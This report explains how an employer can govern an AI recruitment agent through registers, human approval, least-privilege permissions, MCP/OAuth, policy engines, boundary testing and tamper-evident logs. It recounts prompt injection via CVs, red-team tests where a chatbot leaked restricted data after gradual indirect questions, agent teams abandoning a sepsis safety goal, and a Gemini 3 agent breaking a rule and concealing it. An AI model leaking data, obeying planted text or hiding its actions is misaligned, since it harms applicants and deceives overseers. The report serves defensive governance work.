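An organisation needs more than a policy that demands "human oversight". In *A decision-rights register for AI agents in private capital firms*, Coney observes that such a policy can leave open who the human is, where they sit in the workflow and what they should check. Coney recommends a register that records who owns each decision.

In one of IMDA's case studies, the accounting and consulting firm PwC Singapore divided the work this way for an agent that drafts sections of internal reports. A use case owner answers for the decision to use the agent and for its oversight. A risk team advises on controls, a technical team builds the agent and watches for changes in the model, and the staff who use a draft must check it first. The recruitment agent needs a similar split, with more detail about individual decisions because they affect people outside the firm.

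| Field | Entry for the recruitment agent |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Screening applicants for advertised vacancies |
| Owner | The head of recruitment, by name, with a named deputy |
| May do alone | Answer questions about vacancies; book interviews that the candidate confirms |
| Needs approval | Rejections, by the duty recruiter; rankings, by the recruiter for the vacancy, who also reads applications from near the bottom |
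| May not do | Change the selection criteria; make or withdraw job offers |
| Who can stop it | The owner, the deputy, any duty recruiter and the head of IT security |
| Contact for complaints | A named HR adviser who took no part in the decision, with a phone number and an email address |
| Next review | 1 March 2027, or on any change to the model, tools or criteria |

The owner needs the authority and budget to fix or withdraw the agent, so a junior analyst who understands the software would be the wrong choice. Every rejection message should include the contact for complaints, because applicants will never see the register.

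Some agents need less than this. In *An agent's account of what it did is not a record*, Neely (2026) would call formal records "governance theatre" for an agent that drafts summaries or books meetings, and would require them only when an agent spends money, commits the business or advises a customer. This distinction doesn't fit hiring very well, because booking a meeting is trivial in most offices, but a lost interview booking can keep someone from getting a job.

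Neely also describes a demonstration by the software company ServiceNow in which an agent had permission to give refunds under $25. An $18 refund went through and a $40 request did not, because software outside the model enforced the limit. Software outside the model must also enforce the register's limits. For example, the applicant database should not send a rejection unless a recruiter has approved it, regardless of the agent's instructions.

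### Whether human approval works

Naming a recruiter to approve rejections protects applicants only if the recruiter reads the cases. IMDA notes that automation bias is a particular risk with a system that has performed reliably, so a more reliable agent may get less careful supervision. If 5 per cent of the recruitment agent's rejections are wrong, about four of the 76 that the duty recruiter reviews each day are mistakes. After some weeks of agreeing with the other 72, most people will expect the next rejection to be right too.

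The named person may take the blame for decisions they had no real chance to change. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Madeleine Clare Elish, 2019) compares such people to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because they take the blame and so protect the technology and the company behind it. A recruiter is in this position if they have half a minute per case, cannot open the chat transcript and must clear the queue by five o'clock. Real control requires enough time and information to judge the case, and the freedom to say no without penalty.

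X0PA, a company that sells recruitment agents, requires human approval at shortlisting and final selection. It trains recruiters to expect particular failures, such as misreading unusual career paths or missing context in interviews. This is more useful than telling them to be careful in general, because it gives them something to look for. X0PA also shows recruiters match scores and the reasons for a ranking. These could help them catch mistakes, but a fluent, wrong reason could also make them more confident in a bad ranking. The case study doesn't report how often recruiters overrule the agent, or how often they are right to.

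IMDA recommends tracking how often people reject or modify what the agent proposes (the override rate) and how long they take to do so or to approve it (the response time). A low override rate may mean that they are approving everything, and a short response time may mean fatigue or too much trust. A recruiter who clears 76 rejections in 40 minutes has spent about 32 seconds on each, which is hardly enough to read a CV. The override rate is harder to interpret, because it will also be low if the agent is good. To check whether the recruiter is catching mistakes, an employer could add invented applications that clearly deserve an interview, mark them for rejection and count how many the recruiter moves back to interview. IMDA presents no measurements of whether tracking these numbers improves decisions, so a direct test like this seems worthwhile.

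The other common measure is to ask for approval only at the riskier steps. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, can read files freely but needs approval to edit them. Engineers can approve a type of command in advance, but if a later command of that type looks riskier, CodeBuddy asks again and explains the command in plain language.

Even if a recruiter has to approve only the recruitment agent's rejections, there are 76 a day, which takes more than six hours at five minutes each. The employer can pay for those hours, or it can let ordinary software reject applicants automatically on facts that anyone can check, such as lacking a licence the law requires for the job, and keep the recruiter's time for matters of judgement. If no recruiter is available, the rejections should wait, in line with IMDA's advice to deny actions by default when the approval process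 fails.

### Responsibility in teams of agents

A provider may build the recruitment agent as a team, with one agent to question candidates, another to rank them and a third to book interviews. In human groups, people often leave a problem alone because each assumes it is someone else's job, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether teams of AI agents do the same.

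In their main experiment, a single agent or a team had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team had one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95 per cent of cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the safety goal meant treating at least 27 people, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445 per patient. No software could meet both goals, and the researchers measured which one the agents gave up in each set-up. They tested five of Anthropic's Claude models, running each about 30 times in each set-up.

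With the most capable model, Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. Teams were less likely to test the finished software as a whole and less likely to notice that it missed patients. With Mythos Preview, they were also less likely to try to fix the problem when they did notice.

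The researchers then tried various remedies. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety, or requiring coders to report concerns to the manager, did not reliably help either. The best single remedy was to make one coder the safety lead, responsible for the whole system and with authority to change any part of it. Adding a safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, made the results more reliable.

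To see why, Srinivasan and colleagues compared the set-ups again after adjusting for whether any agent had tested the whole system, discovered harm and tried to fix it. The adjustment should shrink any advantage a set-up has over the ordinary team if those behaviours explain it.

| Set-up | Extra sepsis cases caught, compared with the ordinary team | Advantage left after the adjustment |
|---|---|---|
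| Single agent | 24 points | 4 points |
| Group chat | 13 points (not statistically significant) | 3 points |
| Safety lead | 26 points | 6 points |
| Safety document | 15 points | 14 points |
| Safety lead and document | 32 points | 12 points |

The safety lead seems to work mostly by getting an agent to test and repair the whole system. The document works differently, probably by making each coder more cautious. This is fairly good evidence of diffusion of responsibility, but the adjustment shows only an association. Another Claude model labelled the behaviours with access to each run's outcome, though it had to quote evidence from the transcripts.

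The explanation was also weaker in a second task, building a news recommender. There, these behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one of the five models. In a third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead raised the ethics scores of teams running on Claude Opus 4.1 above those of a single agent. All the models came from Anthropic, and none of the tasks involved hiring.

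The gap was also hard to predict. Mythos Preview had the largest gap of the five models on the sepsis task and the smallest, 3 points, on the recommender. An employer therefore cannot rely on a provider's separate tests of each agent and should ask for tests of the whole team. The employer should also ask which agent checks the final result for applicants and whether that agent can halt the others. The head of recruitment still answers for the outcome, because a safety lead of this kind is also software.

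## Limiting the data and tools the agent can reach

The register states what the recruitment agent may do but does not enforce those limits, so the employer also has to control which data and tools the agent can reach. The usual rule is least privilege, under which an agent gets only the data and tools its task needs. Security staff have long applied this rule to employees and ordinary software. It is harder to apply to an agent, because the agent chooses its own steps and nobody can list them all beforehand. This makes it tempting to grant extra access in case the agent needs it.

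### From tasks to permissions

The employer starts by giving the agent its own credential, a digital key that proves the agent's identity to other systems. IMDA recommends tying each agent's identity to a person, a department or a supervising agent, which here means the owner named in the register. If the agent used a recruiter's login instead, its actions in the applicant database would be indistinguishable from the recruiter's, and blocking the agent would lock the recruiter out too. Agents' credentials are easy to lose track of. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) reports that machine identities, which include agents and ordinary automated programs, outnumber human identities in companies by more than 80 to 1.

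*Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), distinguishes between an agent running with no user present and one acting for a particular user. The recruitment agent does both. It questions candidates overnight on its own, and during the day a recruiter may ask it to rebook an interview. IMDA advises recording each time whether the agent acted on its own or for a user.

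The next step is to list, field by field, the data each task needs. To book an interview, the agent needs to know when the interviewers are free, but it doesn't need the titles of their other meetings. The employer then grants access only to the data on the list. After a month, it can compare the permissions with the action log and withdraw any that the agent never used.

Access grants should also expire. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe "just-in-time" access, which begins when a task needs it and ends when the task is finished. The agent holds no access rights between tasks, so anyone who steals its credential then gains very little.

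IMDA's rule of thumb is that people should not be able to give an agent more rights than they have themselves. If a recruiter can see only sales vacancies, an agent acting for that recruiter should see only sales vacancies. The rule restricts the agent less during the overnight work, because the head of recruitment authorises that work and can probably see everything, so the task list has to limit what the agent can reach.

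The recruitment agent needs both access control, which covers the data it can reach, and action control, which covers what it may do at the moment it acts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) makes this distinction.

| Task | Data it can read | What it can do | What it cannot reach | When the grant ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | Vacancy notices and the candidate's own messages | Reply in that candidate's chat | Applications and staff records | When the chat closes |
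| Interviewing by chat | One candidate's application and the job description | Ask questions and record the answers | Other candidates' files | When the chat closes |
| Ranking | Applications and chat answers for one vacancy, without names or contact details | Write scores and a draft ranking | Email, chat, the web and the data kept for bias tests | When the recruiter accepts the ranking |
| Booking | Interviewers' free times and one candidate's contact details | Offer times and write one booking after the candidate confirms | CVs, scores and the details of other meetings | When the booking is made |
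| Rejecting | The recruiter's approval and one candidate's contact details | Send the standard message | Any case without an approval | When the message has gone |

The ranking task reads the most data, so it has no way to send anything out. The tasks that can contact people can read only one candidate's data at a time.

### How delegated access works

Most of these grants will probably rely on OAuth, a standard that lets one piece of software use another on someone's behalf without having their password. For example, people use it when they let a travel app read their calendar. The app receives a token, a string of characters that it presents as proof of permission. The token covers certain "scopes", such as reading or writing files.

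Agents increasingly connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that uses OAuth to control access. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, describes MCP as the most widely adopted way of connecting language models to outside data and tools. The agent's side is the client and the tool's side is the MCP server. A separate authorization server issues access tokens, and the MCP server checks them. The Agentic AI Foundation compares the authorization server to a passport office and the MCP server to a bouncer who checks passports at the door.

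Under the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) specification, the recruitment agent would get access to a calendar roughly as follows:

1. The client asks the calendar server for an interviewer's free times, without a token.
2. The server refuses, indicates where to find the authorization server and should also name the scope that the request needs.
3. The client asks the authorization server for a token with that scope, for use at the calendar server.
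4. The recruiter signs in and approves the request.
5. The authorization server issues the token, and the client sends it with every request to the calendar.
6. The calendar server checks that the token is valid, covers the request and was issued for this server.

The last check matters if someone takes over one of the tools. A compromised calendar server could not use the agent's token to open the applicant database, because the database would reject it.

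If the agent later needs to write a booking, the calendar server again rejects the request and specifies the extra scope needed, and the client can request a broader token. This "step-up" procedure suits least privilege because the agent can start with few rights and request more as needed. However, the client should request its earlier scopes along with the new one, so the agent's rights accumulate during a long task and last until the token expires or someone revokes it.

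An access token that expires after an hour gives little protection if the refresh token behind it lasts for months. Refresh tokens let clients obtain new access tokens during long-running work, and *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) explains that the July revision clarifies how clients request them. The employer should limit how long both tokens last.

An employer shouldn't assume that a tool is secure just because it uses MCP. Authorization is optional in MCP, and the protocol's authorization rules cover only connections over HTTP, the protocol that websites use. A tool running on the same machine as the agent gets its credentials in other ways. If a server refuses a request without specifying which scopes (permissions) are needed, the client asks for every scope on the server's published list. That list should contain only the minimum for basic use, but a careless supplier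 may include every scope.

After the agent logs in to an MCP server, the server has to log in to the system behind it, such as the applicant database, and this second connection also has to be checked. South noted in October 2025 that MCP had not fully standardised this step and that suppliers often built their own solutions. The agent could hold a narrow token for a server that holds an administrator's key to the database. In that case, only well-written server code would stop the agent from gaining access to all the applications.

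### Where delegation strains

OAuth works well when one person lets one program do a known job. South finds it adequate for agents that work inside a single organisation while the user is present, which covers part of the recruitment agent's work. Difficulties arise when an agent's needs vary, or when it serves several people or starts other agents.

Suppliers define scopes in advance, and these may not match a task. For the booking task, the agent needs only the free times of the interviewers on one vacancy. If the calendar supplier offers only "read all events", the employer must either accept that or put a small program between the calendar and the agent that reads the events and passes on only the free times. The program takes some development work, but the employer can also use it to enforce other rules. IMDA suggests using the MCP connection in this way, to filter sensitive data, restrict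 the agent to approved servers and log what passes through.

An agent's access is harder to limit when it serves several people. Suppose the sales recruiter and the finance recruiter share the agent in one chat channel, and each may see only their own vacancies. If the agent has both recruiters' rights, each can learn about the other's candidates by asking it. If it has only the rights they share, it can access almost nothing. South found no popular protocol that supports agents shared in this way. For now, the employer's best option is to run the agent separately for each recruiter, with that recruiter's rights and a separate memory.

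When agents start other agents, the simplest design is to give each new agent the original's credential. A booking agent would then inherit access to every CV. Security Boulevard's *Beyond Chatbots* (2025), an article on South's paper, describes a proposed remedy called scope attenuation, which automatically reduces permissions each time one agent delegates to another. It also describes tokens that name both the user and the agent acting for them, so that a log can distinguish the two. *AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation* (2025) argues that outside parties should be able to verify who delegated authority to an agent and how much. An employer buying a team of agents can ask the provider whether each one has its own credential, and what happens to the other credentials when someone revokes the original agent's.

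More precise permissions also mean more requests for approval. South warns that users may face thousands of them and start approving them by reflex. Approving everything in advance avoids the interruptions but gives the agent rights it may never need. The permission table is a compromise in which the head of recruitment approves each kind of access once and the software grants it for each run.

### Why a permission is stronger than an instruction

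The employer could leave the agent's permissions broad and instruct it never to email one candidate's details to another. This takes little work, and the agent will usually comply. But *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) points out that an instruction only makes a bad action less likely. Nothing blocks the action if the model attempts it anyway. If the agent could break the rule once in each of the 2,000 applications it handles a month, and it complies 99.9 per cent of the time, it will break the rule about twice a month. If the email tool accepts only the address of the candidate concerned, the agent can't send the details to another candidate through that tool, however often it tries.

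Prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text planted in the material it reads as an instruction, makes the difference larger. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, and has no fully reliable way of telling them apart. The recruitment agent is exposed because it reads what strangers send. The planted text could be in a CV, a chat reply or, if the agent may open it, a candidate's website. Telling the agent to ignore instructions in CVs helps, but the model may still follow them. Text in a CV doesn't change permissions held outside the model, so an attacker who deceives the agent gains only the rights the agent has at that moment.

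IMDA's case study of the payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, describes tighter limits. Before each monthly cycle, the HR director issues a credential that lists the records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the maximum bank transfer. Salaries, bank details and identity numbers stay inside a protected hardware environment, and the agent sees only reference codes and the general reasons for any flags. It can't reveal salaries even if someone manipulates it, because it never receives them. It could still make mistakes within its limits, and the case study gives no test results. The recruitment agent can't work entirely from codes because it has to read CVs, but it doesn't need names and addresses to rank candidates.

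Software limits can also fail, because someone may set them wrongly or because a risk doesn't fit a fixed rule. For example, no simple rule can recognise every insulting message to a candidate, and IMDA accepts that a safeguard based on another model may work better in such cases. It makes sense for an employer to use permissions for anything it can state exactly, such as which files and addresses the agent may use, and to use instructions and model-based checks for the rest.

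Excess access has also caused problems outside tests designed to study it. In the cases the ICO asked about, it would have been much harder for the agents to reach Hugging Face without a route to the open internet. Kurtz and Krawiecka cite the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, which they say cost between $5.4 billion and $10 billion, as an example of ungoverned automation. A faulty update to security software caused the outage, so it isn't evidence of how AI agents behave, but it does show how far one error can spread when a program has deep access to many computers.

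### Permitted steps that add up to a breach

Ordinary permissions apply to one action at a time. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that is allowed to read a database and send email. Each action is harmless alone, but reading confidential records and then emailing someone outside the company could be a leak. A permission system that checks only the current action can't distinguish this email from any other.

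They propose a "policy engine", a program outside the agent that checks each action before it happens against everything the agent has done so far in the run. Each policy is a function of four things: the agent's identity, the steps already taken, the proposed next step, and shared facts about what other agents have done. It returns a number between 0 and 1, which they define as the probability that the step would break the policy. The engine combines the numbers into one score:

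v = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the results of the separate policies, and v is the probability that the step breaks at least one of them. One example policy gives every item of data a sensitivity level. When the agent tries to send something outside the organisation, the policy returns the highest level of any data the agent has accessed so far, divided by the maximum level. If the recruitment agent has read a note about a candidate's disability, rated 8 out of 10, and then tries to send an external email, the policy returns 0.8. If a second policy, on the length of the run, returns 0.25, the combined score is 1 − (0.2 × 0.75), or 0.85. The engine could then block the email or ask a recruiter.

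The figures are less exact than they look, because a sensitivity of 8 out of 10 is someone's judgement and there is no basis for treating it as an 80 per cent chance of a breach. The formula also multiplies the results as if the policies were independent. In this case, the score would be just as high if the agent were writing to the candidate about the candidate's own request for a wheelchair ramp. Kaptein and colleagues list how to calibrate risk as an open problem, and their paper is conceptual and reports no experimental results.

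They expect most useful policies to be simple yes-or-no rules, and these seem more promising. Besides requiring a recruiter's approval before any rejection, the employer could start with two:

- Once a run has opened an application, the email tool accepts only the address on that application.
- A run that has opened more than one candidate's file can't use email or chat.

The permission table already keeps the ranking task away from email. Splitting up tasks in this way prevents many dangerous sequences of actions without a policy engine. It fails if the ranking agent can pass its notes to the booking agent, because the two together then have a combination of data and tools that neither has alone. Kaptein and colleagues include the shared facts so that a policy can take account of what the other agent has read.

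A policy engine can prevent a breach only if it checks actions before they happen. If it reads the logs afterwards, it can raise an alarm but can't recall an email the agent has already sent. Some providers supply logs but no way to intercept an action, so an employer buying an agent should find out what the provider offers before signing the contract. Even an engine that checks actions first can miss some if the agent can write and run its own code, because that code might reach a tool without going through the engine. The recruitment agent doesn't need to run code, so the employer can withhold that ability.

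### Testing the limits

A permission table sets out what each user should be able to see, and someone has to test whether those restrictions hold by trying to get past them. City Developments Limited (CDL), a property company in Singapore, had this done for an internal chatbot, built from several agents, that answers managers' questions about the areas of company data they are entitled to see. IMDA's case study describes how the consultancy Knovel Engineering tested seven user accounts against four areas of data. The testers logged in with restricted accounts and, over several turns of conversation, gradually introduced indirect questions about areas the account couldn't see. For example, a user with access only to property data might ask about a hotel's revenue in the last quarter. The testers compared the answers with those that authorised accounts received, so they could recognise a leak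 even when the chatbot didn't present it as one.

The chatbot generally blocked direct requests, and it refused an indirect request made at the start of a new conversation. When the testers asked several legitimate questions first, it complied with the same indirect request. Sometimes it confirmed or corrected a restricted figure that the tester had supplied. A test that used only a longer conversation or only indirect wording would have missed the fault.

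A likely reason is that one of the agents decided what each question was about and whether the user was entitled to an answer. If the databases had checked the user's own rights at every query, the wording should not have mattered. CDL closed the gap, and Knovel confirmed this in a second round of tests, but the fix also made the chatbot start refusing requests to explain its reasoning. The whole exercise, which also covered accuracy and other attacks, took Knovel about 240 hours and CDL about 50. That is a lot of work for a small employer, but not for one that decides 24,000 applications a year. The published results don't include the number of failed tests, so it is unclear how common the fault was.

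Google and several Singapore government agencies tested an agent that operates a computer through the screen, as a person does. The trial began in August 2025 and lasted four months, according to Fintech News Singapore's *Singapore AI Agents Sandbox Reveals Efficiency Gains but Also Significant Risks*. In one of its three uses, the agent helped people apply for social assistance. The testers gave it personal details, some of which the application didn't need, and IMDA reports that the agent entered the unnecessary ones in a significant number of cases. Its recorded reasoning showed that it sometimes considered them relevant and sometimes assumed it had to include everything it was given. In another part of the trial, planted text sometimes led the agent to visit web addresses chosen by the testers.

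IMDA suggests that more specific instructions could reduce the oversharing, but it is safer to withhold the details that a form doesn't need. This is particularly important for agents that use a screen. They can copy anything on a personnel page they can see, and South points out that they bypass the controls built into the usual connections between programs.

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) provides the best figures. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea gave 12 ordinary office tasks to agents built on three models, with no attacker involved. In one task, the agent had to welcome new employees using their predecessors' files, which contained useful handover notes but also passwords and health information. Each institute built its own test environment and ran every task ten times with each model. For each task,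 the researchers wrote yes-or-no criteria for whether the agent did the job correctly and whether it handled the data safely.

Of the 703 runs that finished within the set limits, 189, or 27 per cent, met all the criteria for both correctness and safety. Correct runs were not always safe. In one task, an insistent customer with a late laptop order asked for supplier details that the agent was not allowed to share. In Singapore's environment, two of the three models met every correctness criterion in all their runs of this task, but none of those runs was fully safe, which a check of task completion alone would have missed.

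The exact percentages deserve less weight than the general result, because the same language model judged the runs and played the user. On Singapore's six tasks, the best model was fully correct and safe in 58 per cent of runs in one institute's environment but only 35 per cent in the other's. The researchers deliberately left irrelevant data within the agents' reach, so the study shows what happens when access is too wide, but it doesn't test how much narrower permissions would help. Still, it is strong evidence against giving an agent more data than it needs and trusting it to use only what is relevant.

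To combine these methods for the recruitment agent, the employer can fill a test copy of the database with invented candidates, each with a distinctive false detail, such as an unusual street name. Testers then plant text in some of the CVs, log in as different recruiters and as candidates, and ask direct and indirect questions in short and long conversations. If a false detail turns up in the wrong chat, email or ranking note, a limit has failed. The testers should check what the agent retrieved as well as what it wrote, because an agent may read a file it shouldn't and never mention it. They should also make many legitimate requests to find out whether the limits block the agent's real work.

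### How narrow to make the access

Limiting an agent's access can make it less useful. Stability Solutions, a blockchain company whose practice IMDA describes, gives its 26 internal agents as much information as possible. This lets them notice, for instance, that a planned software upgrade would clash with a marketing event, which an agent limited to engineering files could not do. For an agent that talks to outsiders, however, the company prepares a separate, restricted set of data, and employees vet incoming messages before the agent sees them. The case study doesn't measure the benefits of wide access or any harm from it, but the distinction is sensible, because much of the danger comes from combining private data with untrusted messages and a way to send things out. The recruitment agent would have all three if nobody limited it.

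Badly designed limits may also lead people to bypass them. When Singapore's Government Technology Agency introduced coding agents in October 2025, it allowed no MCP connections. It then tried letting developers connect to approved servers from a sealed-off environment, but simplified the set-up because it was too cumbersome. Starting with tight limits gave the agency time to build central logging and test its safeguards before it widened access.

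The employer can decide most cases by comparing the time a permission would save with the harm its misuse could do. Letting the agent read every vacancy notice does no harm, because the notices are public, and it allows the agent to suggest other jobs to a candidate. Letting it search the web for candidates might occasionally help, but would expose it to planted text and to personal information that should not affect a hiring decision. Access to past applications is harder to decide. It could save returning candidates some typing, but might also let an old rejection influence a new ranking, so the agent could have this access for the chat task but should not have it for the ranking task.

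If the log records 300 refused requests from the agent for the same file in a month, either the task needs something the table left out or the agent is trying to do something it shouldn't. Someone has to read a sample of the requests to find out which. If the task does need more access, the head of recruitment can approve it with an end date, and the testers can rerun the boundary tests before it takes effect.

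## Recording what the agent did

An employer can investigate 300 refused requests only if software outside the agent has recorded them in an action log. Logging has to start before anyone knows the record will be needed, but people who build agents tend to think of it late. For *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 employees of a large technology company who had built systems of several cooperating agents and used them in their own work. One said that developers usually start to think about transparency when something unexpected happens. Another thought that potential users first want proof that a system works and care about transparency only once they rely on it.

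By then the early runs are gone, and the employer can't recover them by repeating the task because, as Kaptein and colleagues point out, an agent may take different steps each time. The employer therefore has to decide what to log before the recruitment agent handles its first application.

### What a stranger must be able to reconstruct

The log is good enough if an investigator who has never seen the agent can use it to work out what happened in a run and why the software allowed it. For the recruitment agent, this requires the following records.

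| Question | What the surrounding software records |
|---|---|
| Who asked for the run, and under what authority? | The person or schedule that started it, the agent's own identity and the approval that allowed it |
| What exactly was running? | The versions of the model, instructions, selection criteria and tools |
| What did the agent do? | Every tool call in order, with the time and the exact inputs |
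| What came back? | The full result of each call, including errors and empty answers |
| What did people decide? | Each approval or objection, who made it, when, and what their screen displayed |
| What did the software block? | Each refused call and the rule behind the refusal |
| How did it end? | Messages sent, records changed and the applicant's new status |

It is easy to forget to record version numbers because they rarely change during a run. Without them, nobody can tell whether a fault began with a particular update. The employer also has to keep the old versions of the instructions, because a version number is useless once someone has overwritten the text it refers to.

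These records are close to what the Singapore Consensus recommends. This statement of research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries and has a companion report on managing the risks of agents. One of its ten principles is auditability, which means that authorised people can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during a run and afterwards. Under this principle, the agent's developer should build software that records inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected. The deployer should adapt the logging to its own use, protect the log and set up alerts. When several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them should keep their logs consistent.

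The principle has no legal force. The companion report supports it with examples of what companies and regulators do or recommend, but presents no evidence that better logs lead to fewer failures. It also calls for developers to record how retrieved information influenced each decision, which software cannot reliably do. A log can show that the agent opened a certificate before scoring a candidate, but a reviewer can only infer how much the certificate affected the score.

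Cheng and colleagues set a minimum of four kinds of record: changes in the agent's state, its actions, its decisions and escalations, and its exchanges with people. They print a short log in which an agent drafts an email, the software pauses it for approval, and the reviewer asks for a different event date instead of approving. A language model decided whether it was time to ask for that approval, and the log includes its reason, which is useful because a wrong decision could have let the email go out unreviewed. However, the log identifies the model without giving the version of its instructions, and it omits the text of the draft, so an outside reader couldn't check whether the next draft corrected the date.

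### One rejection, traced backwards

In the earlier example of divided responsibility, a calendar error led the recruitment agent to reject a strong candidate. A shortened log of such a run might look like this, with codes in place of names.

| Record | Time | Source | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:02:11 | Scheduler | Run 1183 starts, to book an interview for shortlisted candidate 2207. Authority: standing approval from the head of recruitment. Model version 5.2, instructions version 31 |
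| 2 | 09:02:14 | Agent | Tool call to the calendar: free times for interviewer 8, 16–20 November |
| 3 | 09:02:15 | Calendar | Error: too many requests. List of times: empty |
| 4 | 09:02:19 | Agent | Written reasoning: no times are left, so interviews for this vacancy are full |
| 5 | 09:02:20 | Agent | Tool call to the applicant database: reject candidate 2207, reason "interviews full" |
| 6 | 09:02:20 | Applicant database | Refused: a rejection needs approval. Request sent to the duty recruiter |
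| 7 | 11:47:03 | Approval screen | Recruiter 3 opens the request. Displayed: candidate, vacancy, reason "interviews full" |
| 8 | 11:47:09 | Approval screen | Recruiter 3 approves |
| 9 | 11:47:10 | Agent | Tool call to email: standard rejection to candidate 2207 |
| 10 | 11:47:12 | Email | Sent |

When the candidate complains, an investigator can work backwards from the rejection email. The email tool worked correctly, because it sent the message only after a recruiter had approved the rejection. The recruiter took only six seconds, but record 7 shows that the screen displayed just the agent's conclusion, and a recruiter who believed it had little reason to look further. The agent based that conclusion on the empty list in record 3. A full calendar would also have returned an empty list, but record 3 includes an error, because the calendar had received too many requests in a short time.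 Interviewer 8's diary shows four free hours that week.

The employer now knows what to repair. The provider should make the agent retry after an error, the approval screen should show the calendar's response next to the agent's reason, and the HR adviser should reopen the case. The investigator can also search the log for other runs in which a calendar error preceded a rejection. This may be the most valuable use of the log, since those candidates don't know they have grounds for complaint.

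Leaving out a single record would have changed the findings. Without the result in record 3, the agent would appear to have checked a full calendar and drawn the obvious conclusion. Without record 7, the recruiter would probably have taken the blame. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, warns that companies often offer an organisation chart as proof of human oversight. The evidence it recommends includes the named reviewer, their authority to decide, what triggers an intervention and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

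### Why the agent's own account is weak evidence

An agent's explanation of why it rejected a candidate needs checking against the log. Asking the agent is quicker than reading the log, but a language model doesn't look up a stored account of how it reached a decision, so its answer could be fluent and still be unrelated to how it made the decision.

An agent's report on its own work may also leave things out. The forum post *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an agent from an official Kaggle and Google tutorial, running on Google's Gemini 3 model. After an unexpected response from a tool, the agent broke a clear rule in its instructions and concealed this in its answer to the user. In its written reasoning, the text a model produces while working towards an action or answer, the agent recognised the rule and the option of refusing, and it discussed the concealment. This is a single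 case, but nobody had attacked or tricked the agent, so an employer can't assume that agents report honestly by default.

The case also supports logging written reasoning, because it contained information that the answer concealed. How reliable such reasoning is depends on how the developer trained the model.

Anyone who counted only the openly discussed shortcuts would have seen a large improvement. A model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer writing about them, and training reinforces both. Google cites the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The figures show that reasoning can look better while becoming less informative, but they come from one training run and don't predict how often a recruitment agent's reasoning will omit something.

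An employer should therefore ask the provider whether anyone has trained the model or the agent to make its reasoning look acceptable, and whether the log receives the full reasoning or only a summary. The employer should then treat the reasoning as a lead to check against the tool calls. In run 1183 the two agree, because the reasoning in record 4 follows from the calendar result and explains the rejection request. If the reasoning had mentioned a missing certificate, but the tool calls showed that the agent never opened the candidate's certificates, the investigator should have trusted the tool calls.

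### Following a run across several suppliers' tools

Tool calls are better evidence because software outside the model records them, but that software may belong to several companies. Many of the connections to it will use MCP. Duraphe, in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, says the protocol's July 2026 release improved access control. A company can now decide centrally, through the identity system it already uses for staff, which agents may reach which systems. But MCP has no built-in standard for logging or for tracing a task through all the programs that handle it.

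A company can therefore know that the agent had permission to use the calendar but not what it did there. The suppliers of the calendar, the email service and the applicant database may each keep records in their own format, with clocks that differ by a few seconds and no shared run number. To connect a calendar error to a rejection, an investigator would have to match entries by time, which is slow and unreliable if the agent was handling a dozen candidates at once.

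Until a standard exists, the employer can get most of the benefit from a small program that sits between the agent and its tools, which it may already use to filter data. That program can give each run a number, attach the number to every call, and store every request and result in the same format. When one agent starts another, the first record of the new run should include the number of the run that started it. The program cannot record what happens inside a supplier's system, so the contract should require suppliers to keep their own logs and, if possible, to store the run number with each entry.

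### Making changes to the log detectable

After a complaint, some of the people who control the log may have a reason to change it. The employer can reduce this risk by letting only the logging software add records and letting nobody, including the agent, edit them. But an administrator can usually get around such restrictions, so the log should also make any change detectable.

The usual method is a hash chain. A hash function, H, turns any piece of data into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash, while the smallest change gives a completely different one, and with a good function it is practically impossible to find different data with the same hash. In a hash chain, each hash covers the current record and the hash before it:

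h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

Here h(i) is the hash stored with record i, and the chain starts from an agreed value, h(0). If someone changes the time in record 8 to make the recruiter's six-second approval look like six minutes, the record no longer matches h(8). If they then replace h(8) with the correct hash for the altered record, h(9) no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

A hash chain alone is only a small obstacle to someone with full control of the log. They could rewrite everything from record 8 onwards, recompute a month of hashes in seconds on an ordinary laptop, and leave a chain that looks intact. The employer must therefore give the latest hash to someone outside its control, such as an auditor or a timestamping service. Once an outsider holds h(5,000), nobody can alter, remove or reorder any of the first 5,000 records without producing a different hash from the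 one the outsider holds. With the common SHA-256 function, a hash is 32 bytes, and the outsider never needs to see the candidates' data. The provider is a poor choice for this role because it may want to hide the same fault as the employer.

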